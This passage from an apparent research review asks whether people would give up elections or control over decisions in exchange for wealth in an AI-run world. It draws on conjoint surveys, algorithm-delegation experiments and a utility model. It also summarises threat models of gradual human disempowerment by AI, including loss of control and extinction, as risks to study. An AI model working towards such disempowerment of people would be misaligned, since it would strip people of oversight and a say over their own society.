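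The estimate also depends on whether it uses people's ratings of societies or their choices between them. When people had to choose, free elections raised the chance of choosing a society by about 40 percentage points in Brazil and France and by more than 50 in the United States. An extra average income raised it by only about 10 points. Dividing the first effect by the second implies that free elections are worth a rise in income of roughly 400 to 500 per cent, about twice the estimates from ratings. The experiment gives good evidence that people in these three countries care more about elections than about modest gains in income, but it is a poor guide to exactly how much income elections are worth to them.

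Averages also hide a minority who do not care much for elections. Based on estimates for each respondent, about 75 per cent would prefer a society with elections to an otherwise identical one without them. Adserà and colleagues calculated that for a majority to choose the society without elections, its personal and national incomes would both have to be about 400 per cent higher in Brazil and France, and about 500 per cent higher in the United States.

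A good health system could sway people more than money. In France, support for the democratic society fell to just over half when only the undemocratic one had public health care. A slight majority preferred the undemocratic society once it also rewarded effort rather than connections. Americans switched only when the undemocratic society was better on every other feature and about four times as rich. The AI scenario includes excellent medicine as well as high incomes, so estimates based on income alone may overstate how strongly people would resist it.

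These predictions for individuals are unreliable because each person rated only 14 societies. About 40 per cent of French respondents appeared to dislike living in a richer country even when they would be richer themselves. Some may really feel that way, but many of these estimates are probably noise.

### Why the price varies between countries

The same researchers repeated the experiment in eight countries in spring 2025 and reported the results in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026). This time, the societies also differed in how often people were afraid to walk alone at night. Personal incomes ranged from about 0.3 to 2.8 times the national average, so for most countries the researchers no longer had to guess how people would value incomes far higher than any they had shown.

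| Country | How much free elections raise the chance of choosing a society | Income rise the median person needs to give them up |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 49 points | 170% |
| United States | About 25 points | 119% |
| Mexico | About 25 points | 90% |
| South Africa | About 25 points | 80% |
| Philippines | 19 points | 67% |
| India (cities) | 10 points | 46% |
| Singapore | 15 points | 41% |
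| China (cities) | 9 points | 27% |

Adserà and colleagues give different figures for the American price in their discussion paper, from about one to three times the average income. The medians in the table come from their estimates for individual respondents. The American median is about half the earlier figure. Americans may care less about elections than they did in 2021–22, but the drop may also come from the new questions, which gave people more information about safety and showed them larger differences in income.

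The wider range of incomes also showed that the appeal of extra income falls quite quickly as income rises. Raising a person's income from half the national average to the average added half a point to a society's rating, but raising it from 2 to 2.5 times the average added almost nothing. Moving from the middle of the incomes shown to the highest raised the chance of choosing a society by about 20 percentage points. Elections had a smaller effect than this in China, India and Singapore, a slightly larger one in the United States, Mexico and South Africa, and a much larger one in Argentina.

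If people really feel this way, they would find a society ten times as rich as today's hardly more attractive than one twice as rich. For many Argentinians, no income could then make up for the loss of elections, simply because extra money would stop mattering to them. But survey respondents may find it hard to imagine a very high income. They might have pictured a bigger salary and a nicer car, rather than never having to work again.

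People also wanted more money to give up elections when they considered societies where they would earn more. Those considering below-average incomes would give up elections for a rise of about 20 to 50 per cent of the average income, or around 75 per cent in Argentina. Those considering above-average incomes wanted about 50 to 100 per cent. Both groups valued elections about equally, but those considering higher incomes valued an extra dollar less. It would therefore cost a government less to buy out people's political rights while they are poor. If AI made everyone rich before rulers tried to take away the vote, an offer of more money in exchange would be less tempting.

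Similarly, respondents with higher actual household incomes put more weight on elections, though much of this difference was between countries rather than within them. Within countries, the weight people put on elections was most strongly linked to whether they believed their fellow citizens were ready for democracy. Those who believed they were not cared less about elections.

Adserà and colleagues argue that their estimates mostly capture the intrinsic value of elections, because the surveys separately specify income, health care and other outcomes. But a respondent might want elections as insurance, because she doubts that an unelected government would keep the hospitals open. Adserà and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out.

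### Safety, liberties and checks on the ruler

People seem more willing to give up elections for safety than for wealth. For *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States. Respondents chose which of two imaginary countries they would rather be born and grow up in. The countries differed in ten ways, three of which concerned democracy: how leaders came to power, how free people were to speak and organise, and whether the leader had to respect the courts and the legislature.

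On average, people preferred being poorer than most in a country with free elections to being wealthier than most in one without them, by 4 percentage points. But they preferred a very safe country without free elections to a very dangerous one with them, by 5 points. They cared less about limits on the leader. They preferred being wealthier than most under a leader who could almost always bypass the courts and the legislature to being poorer than most under one who could not, by 4 points. They valued wealth and the freedom to speak and organise about equally.

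Not everyone can be "wealthier than most", so this part of the experiment mixes wealth with status. If people care a lot about rank, the respondents' refusal to trade elections for wealth is stronger evidence than it looks, because most people in the AI scenario would gain comfort but not rank. Chu and colleagues also found that people resisted trading elections for a richer national economy, which is closer to what the scenario offers.

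These answers suggest that people might accept rule by AI more easily if it kept elections but ignored courts, parliaments and protesters. They might also accept it if they thought the alternative was chaos. Respondents who had earlier said democracy was important to them were less willing than others to give it up for personal wealth, but about as willing to give it up for safety.

Chu and colleagues found only small differences between their six countries, whereas the eight-country experiment found very large ones. Lu and Chu's *Trading Democracy for Governance*, which used surveys from 72 societies, also found large differences. Asians and North Africans were the most willing to give up democratic principles for practical benefits, and Americans and Latin Americans were the least willing. In many authoritarian societies, most people did not put democratic principles first. The wording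 may explain part of the conflict. Chu and colleagues described specific alternatives to free elections, including military coups and hereditary rule, while Adserà and colleagues said only that there were no free elections, so respondents could imagine a benign government.

Fear may explain another part of the low Chinese price. A person in China who answers an online survey may hide her preference because she worries about who will read her answers, and years of censorship may have changed that preference by shaping what she thinks elections are like. *Gauging Preference for Democracy in Absence of Free Speech* (Chen, Putterman and Ramos-Toro, 2023) uses a task with real money to reveal how people feel about democracy without politically sensitive words. The task was tested on emigrants from Greater China living in North America, who could speak more safely. The test shows that the task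 can work, but emigrants may like democracy more than those who stayed. Without results from people still living in China, we can't say how much of the low price is due to fear.

In a democracy, social pressure more likely leads people to overstate how much they value their political rights, since they may be embarrassed to say they would sell them. Conjoint experiments reduce this pressure, though their choices are still hypothetical. The options differ in several ways, so a respondent who picks a rich dictatorship could have picked it for its hospitals.

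### When money makes the offer worse

An experiment with small sums may not distinguish people who would sell only for a high price from people who would not sell at any price. Offering money may also make a person more hostile. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) studied this reaction among Jewish settlers in the occupied territories, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. The participants considered hypothetical peace deals in which their side would give up something that many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return.

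Some participants read only about the concession, others about the same concession with a large material benefit for their side, and a third group about a deal in which the enemy also gave up something it held sacred. Ginges and colleagues found that, among people who treated the issue as sacred, the material benefit increased violent opposition to the deal and the enemy's symbolic concession reduced it. Atran, writing for Library of Social Science (2018), reports that offers of money or of a life free of political violence can backfire in this way among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians too.

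In the trade-off formula, holding an issue sacred differs from wanting a high price for it. If a man would accept a deal for $1 million, an offer of $500,000 is not enough, but it brings him closer to accepting, so money has a positive effect on his support. For someone who holds the issue sacred, adding money lowers support. The formula then divides by a negative number, and no sum will make up for the loss. If people responded this way about voting rights, a government that offered them wealth in exchange for political power might meet more resistance than one that took the power away without offering anything.

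The existing evidence does not show that most people treat elections like this. In the eight-country experiment, free elections had about the same effect on choices at high and low incomes, so extra income made a society more attractive by about the same amount whether or not it had elections. If most people had felt insulted, the extra income should have helped less, or even hurt, where there were no elections. But the experiment presented income as a fact about a society, not as payment for anything. A better test would describe the same rich society without elections twice, once without explaining its wealth and once presenting the wealth as compensation for the lost vote.

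The results from Israel and Palestine also have limits. Ginges and colleagues measured what people said about violence, not whether they became violent. The participants were in a long conflict with the other side of the deal, and few citizens see their own government or an AI system as that kind of enemy. Still, the response to the symbolic concession suggests that people who reject money may accept recognition. This fits the research on fair procedures, which finds that people value being heard partly as a sign of their standing.

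### Greenland

Greenland is a rare real case in which politicians have discussed paying a whole population to change who governs it. In January 2025, after Donald Trump renewed his call for the United States to acquire the island, the polling firm Verian asked Greenlanders whether they wanted to leave Denmark and become part of the United States. Eighty-five per cent said no, 6 per cent said yes and 9 per cent were undecided. A year later, Reuters reported that American officials had discussed payments of $10,000 to $100,000 per person to persuade Greenlanders to join. That month, the leaders of the parties in Greenland's parliament responded to American pressure by jointly declaring that they wanted to be neither Americans nor Danes.

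The poll does not show what Greenlanders would do for money, because it mentioned no payment and was taken a year before the reports. The party leaders' reply sounds like the reaction of people who hold their self-government sacred, but politicians have positions to defend. To tell a high price from a sacred value, a pollster would have to ask similar groups of Greenlanders the same question with and without a payment. Greenlanders would have a price if support rose with the sum, whereas a fall in support would mean the offer had backfired.

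Even the highest figure, a single payment of $100,000, would cover less than eight months of the extra $13,165 a month that the average American respondent in conjoint experiments wanted in 2021–22 in return for giving up free elections. Greenlanders would presumably still vote if they joined the United States, though as a tiny part of a much larger electorate. They might also refuse for practical reasons, such as losing their free health care, or because they feel threatened by a country that has talked of taking the island by force. So the Greenland poll is good evidence that a rich country's attention does not win people over, but much weaker evidence about how much people value having a say.

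### Rich countries where citizens have little say

Some countries, such as Singapore, already combine high incomes with limited political power for ordinary people. Singapore holds elections, but the same party has governed since 1959. In the eight-country experiment, Singaporeans cared most about safety and next most about income. They were 25 percentage points more likely to choose a society where they would feel safe on 25 more days out of 100, and 15 points more likely to choose one with free elections. Singaporeans might care less about elections because they have learned to live well without a change of government, but the survey can't show this, because people who strongly objected may have emigrated and the rest may be careful about what they tell a pollster.

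In the rich monarchies of the Persian Gulf, citizens receive generous public benefits, and ruling families make most of the important decisions. Qatar held its first legislative council elections in 2021, for 30 of the 45 seats. In a referendum in November 2024, voters approved constitutional changes that ended those elections. The government reported 84 per cent turnout, with 90.6 per cent voting in favour.

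This is limited evidence that rich people will willingly give up a vote, though the choice was large and real. Qatar bans political parties and restricts criticism of the emir, so some people may have been afraid to oppose him, and few would have heard the case against the changes. Some may have voted yes to end a bitter dispute between tribes over the 2021 elections, when the law barred some citizens from voting because of where their families came from. The council also had limited powers, so voters were giving up much less than free elections for a national government.

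Kuwaitis are also rich, but they have a much longer history of electing a parliament with some real power. When the emir changed the voting rules by decree in 2012, tens of thousands protested in the streets. This fits Brehm's claim that people resist losing a freedom only if they believe they had it. The comparison can't prove the claim, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. Many of the Kuwaiti protesters also belonged to an opposition that expected to lose seats under the new rules, so their reasons were partly instrumental.

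Security complicates all these comparisons. Gulf citizens watched Syria, Libya and Yemen fall into civil war after the uprisings of 2011, and may see their rulers as protection from the same fate. Chu and colleagues found that people will give up elections to escape serious danger, so contentment in the Gulf may come more from fear of the wars nearby than from wealth.

Foreign workers in the Gulf are the clearest case of people accepting money without political power. They far outnumber citizens in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Many come from countries with competitive elections, such as India, and earn far more than they could at home. However, most are escaping low wages, and the people who would most mind living without a vote can stay at home. The migrants also keep their original citizenship and usually plan to leave.

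## Experiments and surveys in which the other decision-maker is an AI

None of the surveys about free elections described a government run by machines. Losing control to an AI might feel worse than losing it to other people, if people distrust machines, or better, if they mainly resent taking orders from another person. Researchers have mostly tested this by letting people hand over one of their own decisions, such as a forecast or an investment, to a machine or to another person. Others have asked whether a machine or a person should have authority over people, and the answers seem to conflict.

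### Turning down a better forecaster

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes preferred to rely on a human, often themselves, even when the algorithm had made fewer mistakes. They called this algorithm aversion.

In 2018, the same researchers tried to reduce this aversion by giving people a little control. Participants predicted how well students would do on a maths test, and earned more for accurate predictions. They first chose whether to use a statistical model's forecasts or only their own. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. In another experiment, letting people adjust forecasts by up to 2 points worked about as well as letting them adjust by up to 10.

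People seem to want some control without caring much about the amount. But they may want it only to earn more money, because they think they can spot and correct the model's worst errors.

Zulia Gubaydullina and colleagues (2022) narrowed the finding. People in their study used an algorithm more when they could adjust its forecasts, but having a say over its input data made little difference. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) doubted that people are generally averse to algorithms. They found that people often gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

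### Distrust of machines or a wish to decide

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, developed a way to measure, in money, how reluctant people are to use an algorithm. Participants made a series of choices between their own judgement and the algorithm's, with a different payment for handing over control each time. The payment at which a participant switched showed how much she needed to gain to let the algorithm decide.

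Suppose, for illustration, that a participant answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and earns $10 for each correct answer, so deciding for herself is worth $6 a question on average. The algorithm answers 80 per cent correctly, and she would earn x dollars for each of its correct answers. Relying on it is worth 0.8x on average, which is more than $6 once x is above $7.50. If she switches only when x reaches $9, she turns down offers worth almost $7.20 a question (0.8 × $9), and so gives up as much as $1.20 a question to keep the decision.

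This number measures her wish to keep control only if she knows how good the algorithm is. Someone who wrongly thinks it is no better than she is will hold out for a prize of $10, and her mistake will look like strong aversion. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf therefore ran the experiment with and without information about the algorithm's performance. Informed participants were more willing to rely on the algorithm where handing over control was the more expensive option, but they still used it less than they should have.

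The menu compares the algorithm only with the participant herself, so it cannot show whether people who hold back dislike machines or dislike handing the decision to anyone. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) separated these explanations by adding a human agent. They ran two incentivised laboratory experiments, one on hiring, which involves judging people, and one on forecasting, which involves analysing data. Each participant stated separately how willing she was to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent.

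Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human, even when they knew that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Suppose that delegating always earns people more, and that they delegate half of their decisions to the AI and 40 per cent to the human. A researcher who tested only the AI would attribute the half they kept to aversion to algorithms. But people hold back at least as much from a human, so their reluctance cannot come mainly from a dislike of machines.

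Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that algorithm aversion may come more from a general preference for making one's own decisions than from distrust of AI. The evidence that distrust of AI isn't the main cause is stronger than the evidence for a general preference for deciding. People who are reluctant to delegate to either agent may be overconfident, as participants in the quiz and shape-guessing experiments were, or may not fully believe what the experimenters tell them about the agents. Either would make them keep too many decisions even if they didn't value control for its own sake.

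The results seem to contradict the delegation game that Ferreira and colleagues ran in Japan, where principals paid more to keep a project from a bot than from a person. But that bot set its effort at random, whereas participants in the newer experiments could delegate to an AI that outperformed them. People may prefer a competent machine to a competent person and still prefer a person to a machine that acts at random.

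### Giving an AI a moral choice

Cindy Candrian and Anne Scherer reported in 2022 that people delegate to an AI more readily than to another person, especially when a decision involves losses. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested both findings on a kind of decision where one would expect people to avoid machines most. Each participant chose between a donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and one that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. Hüholt and Szech paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

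Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and others could delegate it to another participant. Those who delegated knew they would never learn the result. To test the effect of losses, Hüholt and Szech asked some participants to decide which of two donation vouchers to destroy. They ran the experiments first with 800 people, mainly students in Karlsruhe, and then with more than 4,800 German and American adults. Some of the adults decided about a real donation and others about an imaginary one.

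| Who decided, and about what | Delegated to the AI | Delegated to another participant |
|---|---|---|
| Students, which donation to make | 17.7% | 4.5% |
| Students, which donation to destroy | 16.2% | 9.0% |
| Adults, a real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Adults, an imaginary donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

People delegated to the AI more often in every version. But losses did not make the AI more attractive, contrary to what Candrian and Scherer's results would suggest. If anything, the gap between the two delegates was smaller when students had to destroy a donation, though that change could be due to chance.

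The most common reason students gave for delegating to the AI was that it would make a better decision, a reason hardly anyone gave for delegating to a person. Hüholt and Szech had trained the AI to imitate participants who chose for themselves, so it had no special insight. Because they did not tell participants this, people could believe whatever they wanted about its ability.

Hüholt and Szech found that adults who could delegate a real decision to an AI rated its ability to make moral decisions at 2.81 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 2.63 when the decision was imaginary. When the available delegate was a person, the ratings of AI did not change. Hüholt and Szech infer that many people talk themselves into trusting the AI because they want to be rid of the responsibility. The change in ratings was small, though, and even the higher average was below the middle of the scale.

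In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), many people let an AI choose between a selfish and a fair division of money in which their own share was at stake. Delegating the choice eased the moral burden they felt. Like the participants in Bartling and Fischbacher's blame experiment, they may have delegated for a benefit that has little to do with how much they value control.

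These experiments show which delegate people prefer when they want to give up an unpleasant decision. But in each version of the donation experiment, at least 70 per cent of people made the choice themselves, although nobody's pay depended on it and delegating was free. Adults delegated 41 per cent of the time when they found the decision very difficult and 17 per cent of the time when they found it very easy.

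### Control weighed against benefits

Who makes a decision and how good the result is can both matter, so researchers need to vary them separately. Gabi Schaap and colleagues did this in 2023 in three experiments with 1,192 British adults. Radboud University's *People are open to algorithms (if they benefit from them)* summarises the experiments for the public. Each participant read a story about a decision on investing their money or finding a romantic partner. The researchers randomly varied whether a human expert or an algorithm decided, whether the expected benefit was high or low, and whether the participant had any control over the decision.

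In Schaap and colleagues' study, participants accepted decisions more readily when they expected a larger benefit and when they had some control. It made little difference whether the decision came from a human or an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues had let people adjust forecasts, but they varied control only over an algorithm, so they could not tell whether people wanted control over machines in particular. Schaap and colleagues' results suggest that people want it over human experts as well.

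Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, reported three more experiments, in which 841 participants compared an algorithm and a human side by side. The two offered different amounts of control and different benefits, so a participant might have to choose between a better result and more say over it. Again, the experiments found only limited evidence that people reject algorithms by default. Participants considered both control and benefits, and weighed them differently in decisions about money than in decisions about romance.

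According to Radboud University, people do not mind accepting an algorithm's decisions if they are reasonably sure of getting something they want. This is limited evidence that people would be content in a rich world run by AI, because the study's participants also cared about control, and they were imagining a single decision in private life, described to them in a few paragraphs. An experiment with real money gives some support to the finding about benefits. When Maximilian Germann and Christoph Merkle (2023) let people invest through a human fund manager or an algorithm, participants had no strong preference between them and mostly cared about returns.

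### Which tasks people give to AI agents

Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis studied how people use AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, in social dilemmas. In these situations, each person gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, an account of Terrucha's 2026 presentation of the work, reports that people delegated again when the AI had earned them more money. Participants also decided what the agents should do, for example by setting their rules or goals, so their willingness to delegate is weak evidence about people who have no influence over an AI's goals.

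Surveys suggest that people who use agents at work want to supervise them. The programming site Stack Overflow surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in May 2026 and found that agent use had nearly doubled in a year to 59 per cent, according to eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss*. But 63 per cent rarely or never let agents work entirely on their own, and 60 per cent stopped them from making unapproved changes. Another 2026 survey, of 1,053 people who build AI systems, found that 90 per cent of teams with agents allowed them to write data. In 65 per cent of teams a human had to be involved, and in 25 per cent the agents had full autonomy.

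Consumers give similar answers. Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* reports that 77 per cent of 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan wanted a human to approve an agent's actions beforehand, and only one in ten were comfortable with agents acting fully independently. Sumsub, which commissioned the survey, sells identity checks and so had an interest in Blackbox's conclusion that adoption of agents will depend partly on verified identity.

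Most of this supervision probably has instrumental value. A developer who lets an agent change a database without approval may lose a week's work, and would check a careless colleague too. The Canadian households hardly ever pressed their override button, so people may also ask for more control than they would use. If agents become reliable, we expect the wish to approve every action to fade, except in people who value giving approval for its own sake. No survey has yet followed the same users long enough to test this.

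### When the decision affects someone else

*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) uses a modified trust game in which a lender can give money to a borrower, who then chooses whether to repay. Lenders were more willing to delegate the lending decision to an algorithm than to a person. But borrowers repaid less often when the lender had delegated, and the drop was larger when the delegate was an algorithm, although the monetary incentives were the same. Borrowers said they repaid less because the lender had not made much effort or been involved.

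This fits the research on fair procedures, which finds that people see how an authority treats them as a sign of their standing. A loan that an algorithm approves may be worth as much as any other, but it does not show that the lender thought about the borrower. Hüholt and Szech describe a 2024 study by Freisinger and Schneider of a hypothetical layoff decision. People deciding on their own behalf were fairly willing to leave the decision to an AI, mainly to be relieved of the responsibility, while those affected by it favoured a human in some conditions.

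People can also react to an AI that predicts what they will do but decides nothing. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (2024), Gorny, Groos and Strobel trained an AI on earlier dictator games to predict how much each new participant would give to a stranger. Participants who saw the prediction about themselves gave less than those who did not. The largest drop came when an earlier participant, acting as overseer, had deliberately withheld the prediction.

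Gorny, Groos and Strobel designed the experiment to study reactance, but reactance does not fully explain the results. Some people may have defied the prediction because it made them feel that their choice was no longer free. But people who never saw the prediction could not have been defying it. They may have resented another person for keeping information from them. Adding a human overseer to an AI system may therefore not make people feel freer if they suspect that the overseer is controlling what they see.

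### An algorithm that redistributes income

In *Ruled by robots* (2024), Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan came closer to the question of who should govern. Participants earned money, which a decision-maker then redistributed between them, as a government does with taxes and benefits. Given the choice between a person and an algorithm as the decision-maker, more than 60 per cent chose the algorithm.

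Chugunova and Luhan found that most participants preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker. Worry about biased decisions, such as a human favouring friends, did not explain this preference. Yet participants rated the humans' decisions more favourably. Participants' choice of decision-maker beforehand was therefore a poor guide to how content they would be with its decisions.

Participants judged the decisions mainly by how much money they got and by their own idea of fairness. They tolerated decisions that departed from their ideal if a recognisable principle, such as equal shares, could explain the difference, but they reacted very badly to a division that fitted no principle. An AI that divides a country's wealth might therefore win more acceptance by following rules people can recognise than by finding a better division that nobody understands.

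Participants could choose whether an algorithm or a human stranger would decide their incomes, but they could not decide among themselves, which is the option that matters most for the rich-but-powerless scenario. Most chose the algorithm over the stranger, but a much larger majority might have chosen to decide together if that had been possible.

### Why surveys favour human authorities

Micha Kaiser, Cass Sunstein and Lucia Reisch (2025) surveyed people in six countries about who should make various decisions and found that strong majorities preferred human decision-makers in serious cases.

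By contrast, respondents in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* chose an algorithm to decide an issue 52.2 per cent of the time, and cost, speed and accuracy strongly affected their choices. The seriousness of the decisions may explain much of the difference between surveys. In an experiment by Spiwoks and others, algorithm aversion became more common as the consequences of a decision became more serious. This is unfortunate, since a more accurate algorithm does the most good where mistakes are most harmful.

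Kaiser and colleagues' survey and the delegation experiments seem to conflict partly because people were asked different questions. Someone who delegates a forecast to an AI does so by choice, usually once, and keeps control over everything else. A person asked whether a judge or an algorithm should sentence criminals has no decision of her own to hand over. She is choosing which authority she and everyone else will live under, and may want one she can argue with, appeal to or vote out.

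This difference alone cannot explain the results, because Chugunova and Luhan's participants also chose an authority and mostly picked the algorithm. At least three other differences probably matter:

- **The stakes.** Redistributing a few pounds or euros in a laboratory is not serious in the way that a prison sentence or a medical diagnosis is.
- **The human alternative.** Hüholt and Szech's human delegate was an ordinary participant with no expertise, and Chugunova and Luhan's was not a trained official either. A survey question about a court or a hospital brings to mind a judge or a doctor.
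- **Real and imagined decisions.** Adults in the donation experiment were 13.8 percentage points more likely to delegate to the AI than to a person when the donation was real, but only 5.3 points more likely when it was imaginary. Imagining the decision shrank the preference for the AI without reversing it, so it can explain only part of the conflict.

No experiment has varied all of these together, so we do not know how much each contributes. The evidence does show that people do not refuse to give decisions to an AI just because it is an AI, and that their readiness to delegate to one does not mean they want it to govern them. Even readers of eWeek's newsletter, who are interested in technology and do not avoid AI, mostly rejected the idea of an AI boss, according to the headline of its article, though they are not a representative sample.

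### Polls about control over AI

The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults in June 2025, and about six in ten said they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives.

This is good evidence that many Americans feel they have too little control, but it does not show why they want more. One respondent may want to keep her photographs out of a company's training data, another may fear for his job, and a third may want voters to decide what AI is allowed to do. Better outcomes or protection could satisfy the first two, and only the third clearly wants a say in collective decisions.

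The question also did not mention that more control might mean higher prices, slower medical progress or lower incomes, and the experiments on benefits suggest that some people would change their answers if it did. A conjoint experiment like the ones on elections could estimate how many. It would ask people to choose between societies that differ in income and in whether citizens, officials or AI systems make the main decisions. Researchers could then compare how much income people would give up to avoid losing their say to an AI with how much they would give up to avoid losing it to a human government.

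## What the findings predict for people who are rich but have no say

No experimenter has offered people lifelong wealth in exchange for their say over society. Writers on AI make predictions about such a trade, mostly from history and economics, without using the research on control.

### What AI writers expect

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects AI to destroy whole classes of jobs but also to make the world much richer. He thinks people "are capable of adapting to almost anything" and that "we'll all get better stuff". He wants the most capable AI to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands. He does not claim that people would be happy without power.

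Scott Alexander wrote the blog post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear ending up in a "permanent underclass". He thinks it unlikely that a few oligarchs will own nearly everything, and tells his readers "you'll be fine" even if they do. He gives the arithmetic in another post, *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in shares becomes $2.5 million. Someone with no savings would stay as well off as today if charities and governments passed on 1 per cent of all wealth, and in the United States they already redistribute about 27 per cent of income.

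AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future that its writers recommend rather than predict. In that scenario, average real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, helped by a "Citizen's Dividend", according to a footnote that one reader quotes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence while keeping their comforts. It argues that states and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because states and markets need human workers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps on a basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy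 booms.

Other writers share this worry. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a prosperous humanity without influence as a third possible endpoint, besides extinction and the collapse of civilisation. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* uses "AGI" for AI that could do nearly all human work. It accepts that governments could pay everyone a comfortable income, but warns of a static society in which today's imbalances of power become permanent. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), David Wood (dw2) worries about the few people who would control the most advanced AI in a world of plenty.

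Most of these claims are compatible, because Altman and Alexander mainly write about living standards, while Kulveit and colleagues mainly write about influence. Alexander also lists "permanent techno-oligarchy" beside the end of the world as something to avoid in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. It remains unclear whether people who lost influence would feel that wealth made up for it.

### Taking the laboratory prices literally

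In laboratory experiments, people gave up about 5 per cent of a payoff to make a simple choice themselves, and up to 17 per cent to keep authority over a small project. If the same percentages applied to a person's whole income and control over their whole life, someone earning $60,000 a year who valued control at 5 per cent would give it up for an extra $3,000 a year. At 17 per cent, she would want $10,200. If AI multiplied her income by ten, she would get an extra $540,000 a year, more than fifty times the $10,200.

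The surveys about elections give higher prices but lead to the same result. In the eight-country survey of 2025, the median person's price for giving up free elections ranged from a 27 per cent rise in income in Chinese cities to 170 per cent in Argentina. A tenfold income is a rise of 900 per cent, so on these figures most people would give up free elections for it and receive far more than the price they set.

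This reasoning assumes that people keep valuing extra money as they get richer. If they come to value it less but still value control as much, the amount of money control is worth to them rises with income, and eventually no amount may make up for losing it.

### When no sum is enough

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a woman's income is w times what she earns today, and that this income is worth −1/w to her. The value rises towards zero as she gets richer but never reaches it, and each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Suppose also that having control adds 0.2.

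With today's income and control, her utility is −1 + 0.2 = −0.8. Without control, she is equally well off when −1/w = −0.8, or w = 1.25, so a 25 per cent rise in income makes up for losing control. If she has control and ten times today's income, her utility is −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. Without control, her utility is −1/w, which is below zero at any income, so no amount of money can make up for the loss.

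In general, someone with income w would need an income of w / (1 − 0.2w) to do without control:

| Her income, as a multiple of today's | Income she would need without control | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 25% |
| 2 | 3.33 | 67% |
| 4 | 20 | 400% |
| 5 or more | No income is enough | |

The result does not depend on the 0.2. If she would sell control today for a 17 per cent rise, the same formula implies that she would refuse any sum once she was about 7 times richer. If she would sell it for 5 per cent, that point comes at 21 times richer. So people who would give up control for a small premium in the laboratory could still refuse any sum in a rich world.

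However, the formula does not predict that people on today's incomes would refuse the bargain. The woman is at −0.8 now and would be at −0.1 with ten times the money and no control, so she would accept. She would refuse only if she were already rich or would get the money either way. The prediction therefore depends on whether people must give up their say to get the wealth.

There is some evidence for a curve like this. Under the formula, a rise from half the average income to the average is worth ten times as much as a rise from 2 to 2.5 times the average, which fits the answers in the eight-country survey reasonably well. But those answers were about imaginary incomes, and people who compare themselves with others may care more about being above the average than about the money.

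In the Zurich delegation experiment, people paid more to make a bigger decision, and the value of deciding stayed close to a constant share of the stakes. This doesn't show that the rich would sell control for the same share of income as the poor, or that a tenfold gain would always be enough, because doubling a small prize doesn't make a student meaningfully richer. Meemann also found that the intrinsic value of a decision right depends on the size of the stakes. In the illustration, this would mean that the 0.2 grows when more depends on the decision, making control harder to buy.

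Extra money might also stay more valuable than the utility function −1/w implies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) argues that a person soon tires of a bigger mansion but may not tire of more years of life, and that someone with the resources of a thousand galaxies could live far longer than someone with the resources of one. If wealth could buy extra centuries of life, even very rich people might sell their say for more wealth.

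### How the experiments differ from the scenario

Four differences between the experiments and the scenario affect the forecast, mostly in the same direction:

| In the experiments | In the scenario | Likely effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| People give up one decision and keep the rest | People lose every say in public decisions | Understates the value of control |
| The loss ends with the session, or an override button ends it | The loss is permanent | Understates the value of control |
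| The sums are a few dollars, or at most some months' wages | The sum is a fortune for life | Overstates refusals by people on ordinary incomes; unclear for the rich |
| The experimenter guarantees the money | Those in power could stop paying | Understates the value of control, perhaps by a lot |

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity could lose control through many small delegations, each of them often sensible. If choices become more valuable as people run out of them, as Freundt and colleagues suspect, adding up the prices people put on single decisions gives too low a total. But the total could also be too high, because a participant in a laboratory has full control of her decision, while a citizen has only a tiny share in a decision that binds millions. Someone who pays to pick her own gamble may care little about having a millionth of the say over a tax law.

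*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. It notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules or take back the authority. The Canadian households that let their electricity company adjust their heaters delegated in this way, since they could press a button or leave.

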